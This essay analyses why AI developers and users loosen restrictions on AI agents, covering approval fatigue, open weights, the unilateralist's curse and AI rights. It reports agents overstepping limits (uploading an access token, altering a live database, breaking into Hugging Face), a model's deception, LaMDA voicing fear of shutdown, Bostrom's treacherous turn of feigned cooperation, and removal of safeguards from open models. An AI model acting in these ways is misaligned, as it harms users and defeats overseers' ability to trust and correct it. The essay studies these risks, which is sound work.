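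Anthropic's own account of the policy gives this concern some support. The company had hoped its example would start a "race to the top", and it credits the original policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks within months. If the promise helped spread caution, withdrawing it could make other companies less cautious. Rivals also have less reason to expect Anthropic to wait, which in a coordination game makes each of them less likely to wait.

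Anthropic's best defence is that an honest, weaker promise is better than one it would not keep. It considered setting the requirements for its higher safety levels low enough to meet easily, but decided that this would defeat their purpose. But a promise to pause matters most when pausing would seriously hurt the company's business. Anthropic kept its promise in May 2025, when it adopted stronger safeguards against chemical and biological weapons on its own and, in its words, "at reasonable costs". It dropped the promise before it had to make a larger sacrifice to keep it.

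### What departing employees reported

Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* quotes his written statement: "Neither company is acting responsibly".

According to Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, Coxon thought that many people at OpenAI had not really understood the danger. He wrote that people at Anthropic understood it well but were racing to be first, believing that they had to build the technology themselves because nobody else would act responsibly. His testimony is useful because he had worked at both companies and because he distinguishes failing to see the risk from deciding to accept it. But it is secondhand evidence of his colleagues'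 motives. He trained models, and his statement was about the race to build more capable AI, so it doesn't show how either company decided what access to give its agents.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), replied publicly that Coxon was correct. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he admitted Anthropic did not yet have a plan for superintelligence. Hubinger also said that the company was trying its best, and Coxon himself had called its efforts sincere. Few employers would let a senior employee agree so openly with a critic, and Hubinger's agreement makes it harder to dismiss Coxon as uninformed. Four days after the resignation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on AI companies to slow down (The Siasat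 Daily), but the timing alone doesn't show that he was answering Coxon.

David Robinson left OpenAI a few weeks later. He had led the writing of its safety reports for 12 frontier model releases and helped draft the Preparedness Framework. In an essay in The Atlantic, he described OpenAI's method, which the company calls "iterative deployment", as releasing systems, looking for problems and improving the safeguards afterwards. He called this trial and error and argued that it "guarantees periodic failures", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). He added that the failures were growing as the systems became more capable.

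The method has advantages when failures are small. Microsoft could limit Bing's conversations to five turns as soon as it saw the problems long ones caused. But an agent with access to other people's systems can do lasting damage before anyone corrects it, as the Hugging Face breach showed. A method that suited chatbots may therefore become too dangerous as companies connect their models to more systems.

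Robinson's main complaint about OpenAI was its confidence. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes him describing a culture of "unimpeded optimism" about solving problems as they arise. He also wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next", which sounds like competitive pressure, but on his account OpenAI might behave in much the same way without rivals. According to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*, he also thought stronger incentives for safety would have to come from outside the companies, so he did not blame culture alone. He had hired a public relations firm before speaking out, though he said the decision was his alone.

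OpenAI replied that it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. It said "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down" and added that it was working more with outside evaluators and improving its monitoring. The reply answers the charge that OpenAI never slows down, but not Robinson's objection to finding problems after release.

The company was also losing other safety staff. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had broken up the Preparedness team, which assessed whether its models could cause catastrophes, and moved senior members elsewhere. OpenAI denied this and said its research leaders in the relevant areas all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026). The reorganisation came while OpenAI was preparing to go public and Anthropic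 was growing faster. The timing is a reason to suspect commercial pressure, but the reorganisation alone is weak evidence of it, because specialists can also work well inside other teams.

### Models that companies held back

OpenAI's claim that it holds models back has some support. On 28 September 2026, days before Robinson's essay appeared, the company cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Voice of Sikkim reports that Jain said the model had done poorly on alignment tests and had shown higher levels of deception. In November, the company acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its new safety requirements slow its releases.

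OpenAI gave up a launch even though it was under heavy pressure at the time, which suggests that competitive pressure doesn't always prevail. Its revenue was growing quickly, but Anthropic had overtaken it, with annual revenue that rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion by May, according to ETV Bharat. In some of the race models, a competitor that has fallen behind, as OpenAI had, should take more risks.

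A self-interested company could also have made this choice for commercial reasons. A model that deceives people is a bad product, and OpenAI's customers would have borne some of the harm and complained. Another incident after the Hugging Face breach would have been especially damaging for the company. In terms of the earlier calculation, OpenAI's own share of the expected harm was therefore unusually high. It also gave up less than the whole value of a new model by cancelling, because it released a different one, GPT-6.1 Sol, the next day.

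Holding a model back can also delay its release only briefly. OpenAI announced in August that Astra might have reached a critical level of cybersecurity capability, and it released GPT-6 Astra in September. The company may have finished the necessary safety work in that time, or it may have hurried because customers and rivals were waiting. Records of what its safety staff recommended, and whether its leaders followed the advice, would be much more informative than the dates, which fit both explanations.

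A company can also limit a release to certain customers. Anthropic initially gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with powerful hacking abilities, only to selected organisations, so that defenders could use it before attackers had anything similar. Members of the public might well have paid for it, so this is better evidence of restraint than cancelling a model that had failed its tests. But a limited release is easier for a company that is ahead, because it gives up only some sales for a while and keeps its most valuable customers. If rivals already sold a similar model, the company would lose business by waiting and would protect far fewer people.

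## How does confidence in an AI system's safety lead people to loosen restrictions?

Developers and users decide that a system is safe enough and give it more freedom far more often than companies hold a model back. People who call a system "safe" may mean that it is too weak to do harm or that it has good values, a distinction Sotala drew. These two beliefs require different evidence and can be wrong in different ways.

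### Unable or unwilling

Someone who thinks an AI system could not do serious harm is judging its abilities. Testers can check this judgement by asking the system to attempt dangerous tasks, but a failed attempt may only mean that they gave it too little time or poor tools. OpenAI, for example, underestimated its test agents before they broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. The judgement can also become outdated even if the model does not change. A model that can only recommend a bank transfer can make one once its owner connects a payment account.

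Someone who thinks a system would not want to do harm is judging its goals, mainly from its past behaviour, often in situations unlike those it will meet later. Even if the judgement is right, it covers only part of the risk. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons why a programming agent might do something dangerous. It may overstep its instructions while trying to help, misjudge the effects of an action, fall for a prompt injection, or pursue a goal of its own. Good intentions rule out only the last. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks an agent to clean up old branches, which are parallel versions of a project's code. The agent tries to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the ones on her own machine.

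A developer may believe both that a system is unable to do deliberate harm and that it is unwilling to. The system will do such harm only if both beliefs are wrong. Suppose the developer thinks each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 1%. But a model that is more capable than its testers realise may also be better at recognising a test and behaving well during it. If the belief about its goals has a 50% chance of being wrong when the belief about its abilities is wrong, the chance that both are wrong is 5%.

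### The treacherous turn

*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes a scenario in which a good record could lead careful people to release a dangerous AI. Companies use AI to run trains, cars and military robots. Some fatal accidents happen, and investigators trace them to the systems' poor judgement. Engineers make the systems smarter, and the accidents become rarer. People conclude, with data to support them, that smarter AI is safer AI.

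A research group then builds a much more general AI and tests it in a sandbox. The AI behaves better as it becomes more intelligent. Anyone who still objects has to explain why earlier warnings proved wrong and argue against large industries and scientists who have built careers on the technology. The researchers let the AI out, and it turns on them. Bostrom calls this a treacherous turn, in which an AI cooperates while weak and strikes without warning once it is strong enough to succeed.

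In this story, the researchers' tests can't distinguish a friendly AI from a hostile one that is waiting to act. Suppose the researchers initially think there is a 60% chance that the AI has good goals, a 30% chance that it has bad goals and shows them, and a 10% chance that it has bad goals and hides them. If long testing finds no sign of bad goals, they can rule out an AI that shows them. The chance that the AI is good rises from 60% to about 86%, so the researchers are right to feel more confident. But the chance that it is hiding bad goals also rises, from 10% to about 14%, and more tests of the same kind won't reduce it.

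Bostrom also describes a treacherous turn in which the AI's early good behaviour is sincere. The AI's goal is to make its sponsor happy, and for years the only way it can do this is to be useful and pleasant. Eventually it becomes clever enough to see that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. Its goal has not changed, but its earlier behaviour was a poor guide to what it would do with more options.

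### Barnett's reply

Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI risk, objected that language models of GPT-4's generation were already general AIs and did what people wanted, without feigning cooperation until they could seize power. They could explain what an off-switch was without showing any drive to stop people from using it. Barnett did not conclude that alignment was solved, but he thought that people who had expected even this much to be difficult should become more optimistic.

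Barnett's critics replied that such models were barely agents. A system that cannot carry out a long plan has no reason to start one, so its obedience is weak evidence that a system capable of long plans would also obey. They also pointed to Bostrom's sponsor example, in which the AI is sincere until it becomes more capable. Barnett accepted that this was possible, but expected models to become more independent over the next few years while remaining about as willing to accept correction.

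Models have since become far more independent, and the results are mixed. In March 2026 Anthropic wrote that it tested for models pursuing goals of their own but did not see this in practice. Its internal log did record cases of agents overstepping, including one that uploaded an engineer's access token to a company computing cluster and one that tried to alter a live database. These agents did things their users had not wanted, but they were apparently trying to finish their tasks, which supports Barnett on their motives.

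Later events were harder to reconcile with his optimism, especially the break-in at Hugging Face and the deception that led OpenAI to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra. Both show that a model can misbehave seriously long before it could take over anything, though neither closely resembles Bostrom's patient AI, which would have avoided giving its developers such a clear warning. Researchers still don't know whether some models that pass their tests are hiding bad goals, because the models would behave equally well in either case.

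### The limits of a clean record

Even without deception, a clean record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Suppose an agent has completed 1,000 sessions without a serious incident. If sessions are independent and each has a probability p of a serious incident, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)^1000. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.3%. In general, the bound for a clean record is roughly three divided by the number of sessions.

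Even a 0.3% failure rate would mean 3,000 failures over a million sessions. The true rate may be far lower, but very different rates would usually produce the same clean record.

| True failure rate | Chance of 1,000 clean sessions | Expected failures in a million sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 in 1,000 | 5% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 1 |

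A vendor would need about three million sessions without a failure to show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million. It would also need to notice every failure. If users spot only half of them, the upper bound on the rate after 1,000 sessions with no observed failures doubles to 0.6%.

The sessions must also be different enough to count separately. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that an outside company, Trajectory Labs, made 720 prompt injection attempts against the newest Claude models and none succeeded. The testers used 72 scenarios and ran each ten times. If all 720 attempts were independent, the upper bound on the success rate would be about 0.4%. If repeated runs of one scenario nearly always end the same way, the evidence is closer to 72 attempts, and the bound is about 4%. The testers had also developed their attacks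 against an older Claude model, while a real attacker could keep adjusting an attack until it worked on the new one.

Finally, the bound holds only while the model and its tasks stay the same. A user who has watched an agent draft 1,000 emails without trouble may decide to let it make payments, even though she has no evidence about how it handles them. Vendors also replace their models often, and each new model starts without a record of its own.

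### How approval habits change

Anthropic's Claude Code originally asked users for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. The company's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared new and experienced users who had signed up after 19 September 2025. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent work without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

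Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that they had replaced step-by-step approval with active monitoring. That is plausible, but many interruptions had little to do with safety. In 32% of them the user was adding technical information or correcting the agent, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* says of the same result that experienced users did not intervene much more often.

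The comparison doesn't prove that experience made people more trusting. Anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time the study came out had averaged about five a day, and such heavy users may have wanted more automation from the start. Some of the change may also have come from people discovering a setting they would have preferred on their first day. The data cover one company's product, which people use mostly for software work.

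By August, users were approving 97% of permission requests, up from 93% in the figures Anthropic had published in March. This could still be good oversight if about 97% of the commands were harmless and people rejected the rest, so Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. They worked on a coding task, knowing they were being evaluated but not for what. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it.

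Testers' attention also seemed to fade with repetition. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated checker blocked 89% of the same commands. People caught only six that the checker missed, so adding a typical human reviewer would have raised the number caught from 937 to 943.

The testers had less reason to be careful than most users, because a mistake in the test environment could not damage their own work. But real users show signs of the same fatigue. In June 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission checks switched off. People were much more demanding when Claude showed them a whole plan, rejecting 39% of plans. They may be willing to supervise an agent when there is a real decision to make, but not to inspect hundreds of nearly identical commands.

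In August Anthropic made the automated checker, called auto mode, the default for most individual and team subscribers. This replaced a human check with one that had caught far more in the experiment. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the change, since agents can work longer when they don't have to wait for approval. The checker does worse on some real mistakes than on obvious planted ones. In the company's March tests, it missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that agents had actually attempted. Anthropic acknowledged then that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for people who carefully reviewed every action.

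### Normalization of deviance

Whole organisations can become less careful in a similar way. The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term "normalization of deviance" for the way people in an organisation come to treat departures from a safety standard as normal. Her best-known case is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch in 1986. Engineers had seen damage to the rubber seals in the booster rockets on earlier flights, but because those flights returned safely, managers came to accept damage that should have worried them.

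In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, an essay on his security blog Embrace The Red, Johann Rehberger argues that AI companies are repeating this pattern. Developers know that language models make mistakes and can obey hidden instructions, so they should check a model's output before it can do anything important. But the output is usually fine, so they let agents act on it directly and drop human review because "it worked last time". The temporary shortcut becomes routine, and people forget why the safeguard existed. Rehberger thinks competition and the wish to save money speed this up.

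People can loosen restrictions without believing that the system is perfectly safe or deciding to take a larger risk. Claude Code users, for example, can write rules that let certain commands run without approval. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of its command-line version had written at least one such rule, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Many of the rules were so broad that they allowed almost any command. Each rule saves the user a few clicks, and most of the time nothing bad happens.

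Near misses can make the problem worse if people treat them as successes. Suppose an agent tries to delete a live database twice in 1,000 sessions and a checker stops it both times. Its operators could conclude that their safeguards work. But if the checker stops 89% of such attempts and attempts continue at the same rate, they should expect to lose a database about once every 4,500 sessions.

The comparison with Challenger is less exact than Rehberger suggests. The shuttle's engineers had a standard that the damaged seals violated, while people who use AI agents are still working out what the standard should be. Dropping a rule can be reasonable if people have learned that it was useless, and Anthropic's experiment suggests this is true of routine approvals. The term fits best when an organisation stops following a rule it still officially has, without new evidence that this is safe.

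In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, a short post about Rehberger's essay, Willison (2025) asks whether anyone will care about prompt injection before it causes a spectacular loss. His worry is reasonable, because a developer that pays for protection against an attack that never comes may look wasteful compared with one that skipped it.

### The unilateralist's curse

When several people or organisations can each decide separately how much to trust a system, the most optimistic of them may decide for everyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that this can happen even if everyone making the decision cares only about the common good.

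Suppose releasing a certain AI system would be a mistake, and each developer able to release it has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe. With one developer, the chance of a mistaken release is 5%. With 20 developers, the chance that all of them judge correctly is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one releases the system is about 64%. The risk grows with the number of developers, even if none of them becomes less careful.

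In the general version, an action has a true value V, which is negative if the action would do more harm than good. Each actor estimates V with a random error and acts if the estimate is above zero. If V is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, each actor has a 16% chance of acting wrongly. With four actors, the chance that at least one does is about 50%.

The unilateralist's curse is named after the winner's curse in auctions. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) explains that the winning bidder may have paid too much. The highest bid tends to come from the person who most overestimated the item's value, so a sensible bidder offers less. Bostrom and colleagues suggest a similar correction. In one version of their model, a lone actor should go ahead if they estimate that the action has any positive value, but one of four actors should do so only if their estimate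 is at least 1, the size of a typical error.

Actors could also agree not to go ahead alone. In the example with 20 developers, requiring a second developer to agree that the release is safe cuts the chance of a mistake from 64% to 26%, and requiring a third cuts it to under 8%. Biologists did something like this in 1974, when they paused research on recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different organisms) until they could discuss its safety together.

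These figures assume that developers make independent errors. But developers read the same research and use similar tests, so they are likely to make some of the same mistakes. If all 20 always reached the same verdict, the chance of a wrong release would fall back to 5%, but asking for a second opinion would no longer help. The figures also assume that one actor can bring about the whole result alone. This fits open weights well, because nobody can recall the weights once others have copied them. It fits less well when a company connects its own agent, since the company can disconnect it and its rivals' agents may behave differently.

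The curse can also work in reverse, by blocking a beneficial release. If 20 developers must all agree to the release and each has a 5% chance of being too cautious, at least one blocks it 64% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues also concede that history doesn't clearly favour conformity. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret US study of the Vietnam War, although most of his colleagues with access would presumably have opposed it. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* builds on this concession to defend people who act alone. But the cases people remember may be unusually successful, and a leak differs from the release of an AI system that could harm people everywhere. For such a system, waiting for a second opinion usually does little harm compared with a serious mistake.

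### When confidence is earned

People often loosen restrictions on a technology because they have learned that it is reliable. Passenger lifts once had human operators, and few people would want the operators back. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* argues more broadly for treating AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, without drastic new policies or technical breakthroughs. On that view, giving a system more freedom as it proves reliable is an ordinary part of adopting a technology.

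Much current use fits this description. Anthropic examined nearly a million actions by agents its customers had built. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic could not always tell whether an action was real or part of a test. Still, the figures suggest that most people don't start by giving an agent the power to do something disastrous.

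A good record justifies more freedom when the possible losses are small and the new task resembles the old one. Suppose an accountant has checked 2,000 invoices that an agent prepared and found four serious errors, a rate of 0.2%. She considers letting it pay invoices of up to $200 without her review. Even if every error lost the full amount, the average loss would be 40 cents per invoice. If checking one takes two minutes and her time costs $30 an hour, each check costs $1, so she is right to stop checking. For invoices of $200,000, the average loss at the same error rate would be $400 per invoice, and she should keep checking.

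She also has to consider whether her decision will change which invoices she receives. She built up the record while reading every invoice, which discouraged fraud. If swindlers learn that nobody reads invoices below $200, they have a reason to send many for $199.

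## Who would release an AI system on principle?

People who loosen the restrictions on an AI system usually expect to save time or money. Others might release one because they think it is right, even if doing so harms them. Some want to spread the power of AI widely, and some believe that an AI deserves its freedom. A few would accept machines as humanity's successors, and others think that people will die if AI is delayed. So far, only the first of these motives, a belief in openness, has clearly helped to put important models beyond their developers' control.

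### Openness

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up control over what the model connects to. The weights do nothing by themselves, but anyone who downloads them can run the model, give it tools and accounts, and keep it running after the developer would have shut it down.

Alex Gladstein, who helps activists use AI through the Human Rights Foundation, makes the moral case for releasing open-weight models in the Journal of Democracy article *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*. He imagines a dissident planning a protest overnight. If she uses ChatGPT or Claude, her questions go to a company's servers, where a government can demand them or a spy can steal them. A model on her own laptop sends nothing out. It also doesn't require a credit card from a trusted bank, which many people under authoritarian rule lack. Gladstein admits that models small enough for a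 phone are too weak to run the agents that activists need.

Supporters also argue that openness makes AI safer. Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), signed by more than 270 companies and organisations by early August, argues that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, while many people can examine an open one. Hugging Face's experience in July gives this some support. The company tried to analyse the break-in with leading American models, but their safeguards blocked the work, so it switched to GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, according to Straight Arrow News' *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn’t invited*.

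People sometimes release AI systems without the developer's permission. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA to researchers who applied. About a week later, someone posted the files on the forum 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies but could not recall them all. One leaker was enough, however careful the other researchers were, as the unilateralist's curse predicts. The leaker's motive is unclear, and there is no evidence that it was concern for LLaMA itself. That July, Meta published the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download.

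Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the Future of Life Institute, objects that nobody can undo such a release. In AI Frontiers' *Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity* (2025), he points out that the kind of training that gives a model its safeguards can also remove them. With Llama 2, this cost about $200 in server fees. He expects someone to do this to any powerful open model, either to get it to do what it refuses to do or for fun. He compares a released AGI to an invasive species such as the cane toad, except that it could also plan, earn money and improve itself.

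Current practice supports Aguirre's point about safeguards. Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated", meaning altered to stop refusing requests, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. The industry letter also concedes that developers lose control of weights once they publish them.

Mistakes in an open model are more expensive because people can keep using uncorrected copies. Suppose a flaw causes $1 million of harm a day. If the developer of a closed model corrects the flaw after a month, the harm totals about $30 million. If people keep using uncorrected copies of an open model for three years, it totals about $1.1 billion.

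The disagreement is mainly about which models are too dangerous to publish. Dario Amodei, in a post for Anthropic, calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and opposes a ban. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release. He also doubts that wide access always favours defenders, because an attacker might make a dangerous virus quickly while a defence against it takes years. Anthropic sells closed models and would benefit from restrictions on open rivals, but testing both kinds is a reasonable way to decide which are too dangerous to release.

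Openness can also reduce caution before anyone releases a dangerous model. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2017) distinguishes the technical problem of getting AI to do what its designers intend from the problem of getting its owners to use it for the common good. Sharing code and ideas helps with the second problem, because a small group is less likely to monopolise the technology. But it makes the technical problem harder by bringing competitors closer together. If the final safety work takes six months and a rival is three months behind, a leader that finishes the work loses its lead. By the formula from *Racing to the Precipice*, if openness cuts a leader's advantage from 0.3 to 0.1 at an enmity of 0.5, the safety it can keep falls from 0.6 to 0.2.

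Supporters of openness sometimes reply that many AIs would keep one another in check. Bostrom doubts this, partly because systems built from the same published code may share a flaw. He is more positive about developers being open about their safety methods and goals.

Bostrom's argument applies most strongly to developers that publish their research as they produce it. A company that publishes an older model gives away less of its lead. In *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, Perrigo (2026) reports that in July 2026 open models were widely considered three to six months behind the best closed ones.

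### When openness is good business

Nvidia led the campaign for open weights in 2026, and it sells chips that people need whether they run open or closed models. Bostrom's 2017 paper explains why a company in this position might give away something valuable. A software firm, for example, can offer a program for free and charge for technical support. Openness also helps companies hire talented researchers, who want to publish their work and build a reputation.

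Customers have commercial reasons too. Airbnb, Uber and Coinbase use Chinese open-weight models that cost 60% to 90% less than American alternatives, according to Straight Arrow News. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the industry letter appeared while the US government was considering restrictions, after one such model, Kimi K3, came close to the best American systems at a fraction of the cost.

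Signing a letter requires little of a company. Shivam observes in *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge* that Google and OpenAI supported the letter but did not join Nvidia's alliance to share security tools. Both keep their leading models closed. Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Greg Brockman praised "access" in general terms but did not directly oppose a ban.

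A company's commitment to openness is easier to judge when openness conflicts with its other goals. In early 2024, Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta would build AGI and open-source it. In July 2025, he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source. He may have become more worried about safety or less willing to give away a valuable product. Either way, Meta did not treat openness as a principle to follow regardless of the consequences.

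### The AI's own interests

In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who had been testing LaMDA, published conversations in which the model's replies described it as a person and expressed a fear of being switched off. Lemoine concluded that it was sentient. He wanted Google to seek its consent before experimenting on it, and he invited a lawyer to talk to it. Google replied that its reviewers had found no support for his claims. It suspended him for breaching confidentiality and dismissed him in July.

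LaMDA's replies were weak evidence of sentience, because it had learned from human writing, which is full of such fears. Lemoine still believed that his employer was treating a person as property, and he tried to change this by going to his managers, a lawyer and the press. There is no sign that he tried to copy the model or connect it to anything.

Later campaigners have also mostly asked for better treatment. When OpenAI removed its model GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, some users protested that they had lost a companion. They wanted OpenAI to keep running the model, which would have left it under the company's control, and OpenAI soon restored it for paying customers. That November, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, partly in case the models have interests that matter, though a model in storage is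 more tightly contained than one in use.

A 2026 petition, *End Torture, Humiliation, and Coercive Abuse in AI Interactions. Set Ethical Standards*, responds to a public project that manipulated representations of pain and pleasure inside language models by calling for rules on such experiments. In *AI Prejudice is on the Rise*, the blogger mvaleadvocate makes the underlying moral argument that if there is a serious chance something can suffer, people should not wait for certainty before they stop doing things that might hurt it. The stakes could be large even if the chance is small. If each of five million running copies has a 1% chance of being able to suffer, the expected number of sufferers is 50,000.

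This argument supports treating AI systems carefully, but it doesn't show that anyone should free them. A released system might still suffer, and it might harm people. A developer could stop a cruel experiment without giving the model internet access.

In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue against granting AI systems personhood at all. They consider consciousness necessary for human-like rights and think current neural networks are unlikely to have it because of how they are built. They also argue that even conscious systems would not have the right kind of consciousness for personhood, particularly as leading systems increasingly work as swarms. If a thousand copies start work in the morning and the company merges their results at night, it is hard to say how many persons there were. Their case depends on disputed theories of consciousness, so it gives a reason to doubt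 that current models are persons but cannot rule out that they are.

In a 2023 survey by the Sentience Institute, an American research organisation, about one in five US adults said that some AI is already sentient. 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI, but 69% supported a ban on developing it. Many people who take the possibility seriously would therefore rather not create such systems than release them.

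### Would freedom make AI safer?

Some writers support AI rights for the sake of human safety. The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose letting AI systems own property, make contracts and bring lawsuits. They argue that an AI has little to lose by deceiving people who can delete or retrain it whenever they like, and that owning property would give it something to lose. Even an AI that wanted only to make paperclips could buy a factory rather than risk being shut down for stealing one.

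Suppose a successful rebellion is worth 1,000 to an AI and a failed one is worth nothing. If obeying the law is also worth nothing to it, any chance of success makes rebellion attractive. If rights make a lawful life worth 10, the AI should rebel only when its chance of success is above 1%. This could deter a weak AI. But if a more capable AI had a 20% chance of success, its lawful life would have to be worth more than 200 to deter it. Rights therefore become a weaker deterrent as AI becomes more powerful, unless humans keep offering more.

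An AI with property may also want things that the law still forbids. Critics of the proposal argue that changing what is legal affects which rules an AI wants to break but doesn't remove the incentive to break them secretly.

Sotala and Yampolskiy discuss a similar proposal by the economist Robin Hanson, who hoped that AIs would respect human property much as younger people let pensioners keep their savings. They reply that AIs might prefer to replace humans with better trading partners. Their example is Britain's working horses, whose numbers fell from 3.25 million in 1901 to fewer than two million in 1924 as engines took over their work. Every horse could have kept working at a low enough wage, but that wage would not have paid for its feed. Clever AIs could also leave people with almost nothing through a series of legal but foolish trades.

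Arguing for legal rights is different from releasing a system unlawfully. A legislature could grant rights gradually, attach duties to them and keep some means of enforcement. An employee who secretly copied a model to an outside server would give it no rights, because no court would recognise its property or contracts. The model would still have strong reason to hide, which Salib and Goldstein want to avoid. But granting legal rights could eventually lead to much more connection to the outside world, because an AI needs accounts and a way to communicate before it can own things or trade.

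### Replacement by machines

A few writers think it would be acceptable, or even good, for machines to replace humanity. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe two versions of this view. The philosopher Eric Dietrich argues that humans harm other species and have evolved to hurt one another, including through child abuse, rape and racism. In his view, our extinction would not matter if machines kept only the good side of humanity. The AI researcher Hugo de Garis writes that the survival of one planet's inhabitants is irrelevant in a galaxy with hundreds of billions of stars, and that it would be better if more intelligent beings replaced them.

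Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, drew new attention to the idea in a 2023 talk. He argued that succession from humanity to AI is inevitable, and that people should prepare for it and not fear it.

Bostrom's main reply is that intelligence does not guarantee value. Highly intelligent machines might not be conscious and might have no interest in friendship, humour or art. A galaxy full of such machines could contain almost nothing of value. De Garis's argument from scale also applies to the machines themselves, because machines on one planet would be just as insignificant as the humans they replaced.

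Supporters of Dietrich's version have a reason to keep AI contained for now, because it depends on machines having humanity's virtues without its vices, and nobody knows how to guarantee that. Someone who released an AI today might replace humanity with something worse by Dietrich's own standard. Sotala and Yampolskiy add that our descendants could become very different from us without anyone alive today having to die.

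There is no known case of anyone releasing an AI system to bring about succession. The view could still make a developer less cautious. In the earlier calculation, someone who did not mind human extinction would leave it out of the harm, H, and so accept a much higher probability of disaster. But there is no good evidence that this has changed any company's decision about connecting a system.

### The cost of waiting

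The case for urgency starts with the number of people already dying. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) notes that about 170,000 people die every day and that superintelligence might cure most of the causes, including ageing. He compares building it to having risky surgery for a disease that would otherwise be fatal.

Bostrom assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligent medicine kept everyone's yearly risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, they could expect about 1,400. An immediate launch with a probability x of killing everyone therefore increases life expectancy if

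(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 97%.

This threshold depends heavily on how many years of life success would add. Bostrom also considers a gain of only 20 years, which lowers the threshold to 33%. The table applies both assumptions to people with different remaining life expectancies.

| Years left without superintelligence | Highest acceptable risk if success means 1,400 years | Highest acceptable risk if success adds 20 years |
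|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 95% |
| 40 | 97% | 33% |
| 80 | 94% | 20% |

The first row describes the desperate person in Sotala's scenario, who would free a dangerous AI for a small chance of rescue. The comparison with surgery fails here because a patient who agrees to an operation risks only their own life. Someone who frees a dangerous AI also risks the lives of children who have 80 years ahead of them and have not agreed to the risk.

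A more detailed model by Bostrom includes the option of waiting for AI to become safer. Suppose people have a 2.5% chance of dying each year, and safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk from AI each year. If that risk starts at 10%, a person has a 90% chance of surviving to benefit from an immediate launch, but only about an 89% chance if the launch comes a year later. If it starts at 50%, waiting about nine years gives the person the best chance, about 64%. Waiting helps only while the risk from AI falls fast enough to outweigh the chance of dying in the meantime.

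This conclusion depends on whose interests count. Bostrom considers only people alive now. If future generations count too, extinction is far worse, and he showed in 2003 that even very long delays could be worthwhile. In a note introducing the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he emphasises that the paper leaves out other important factors. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom nevertheless reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

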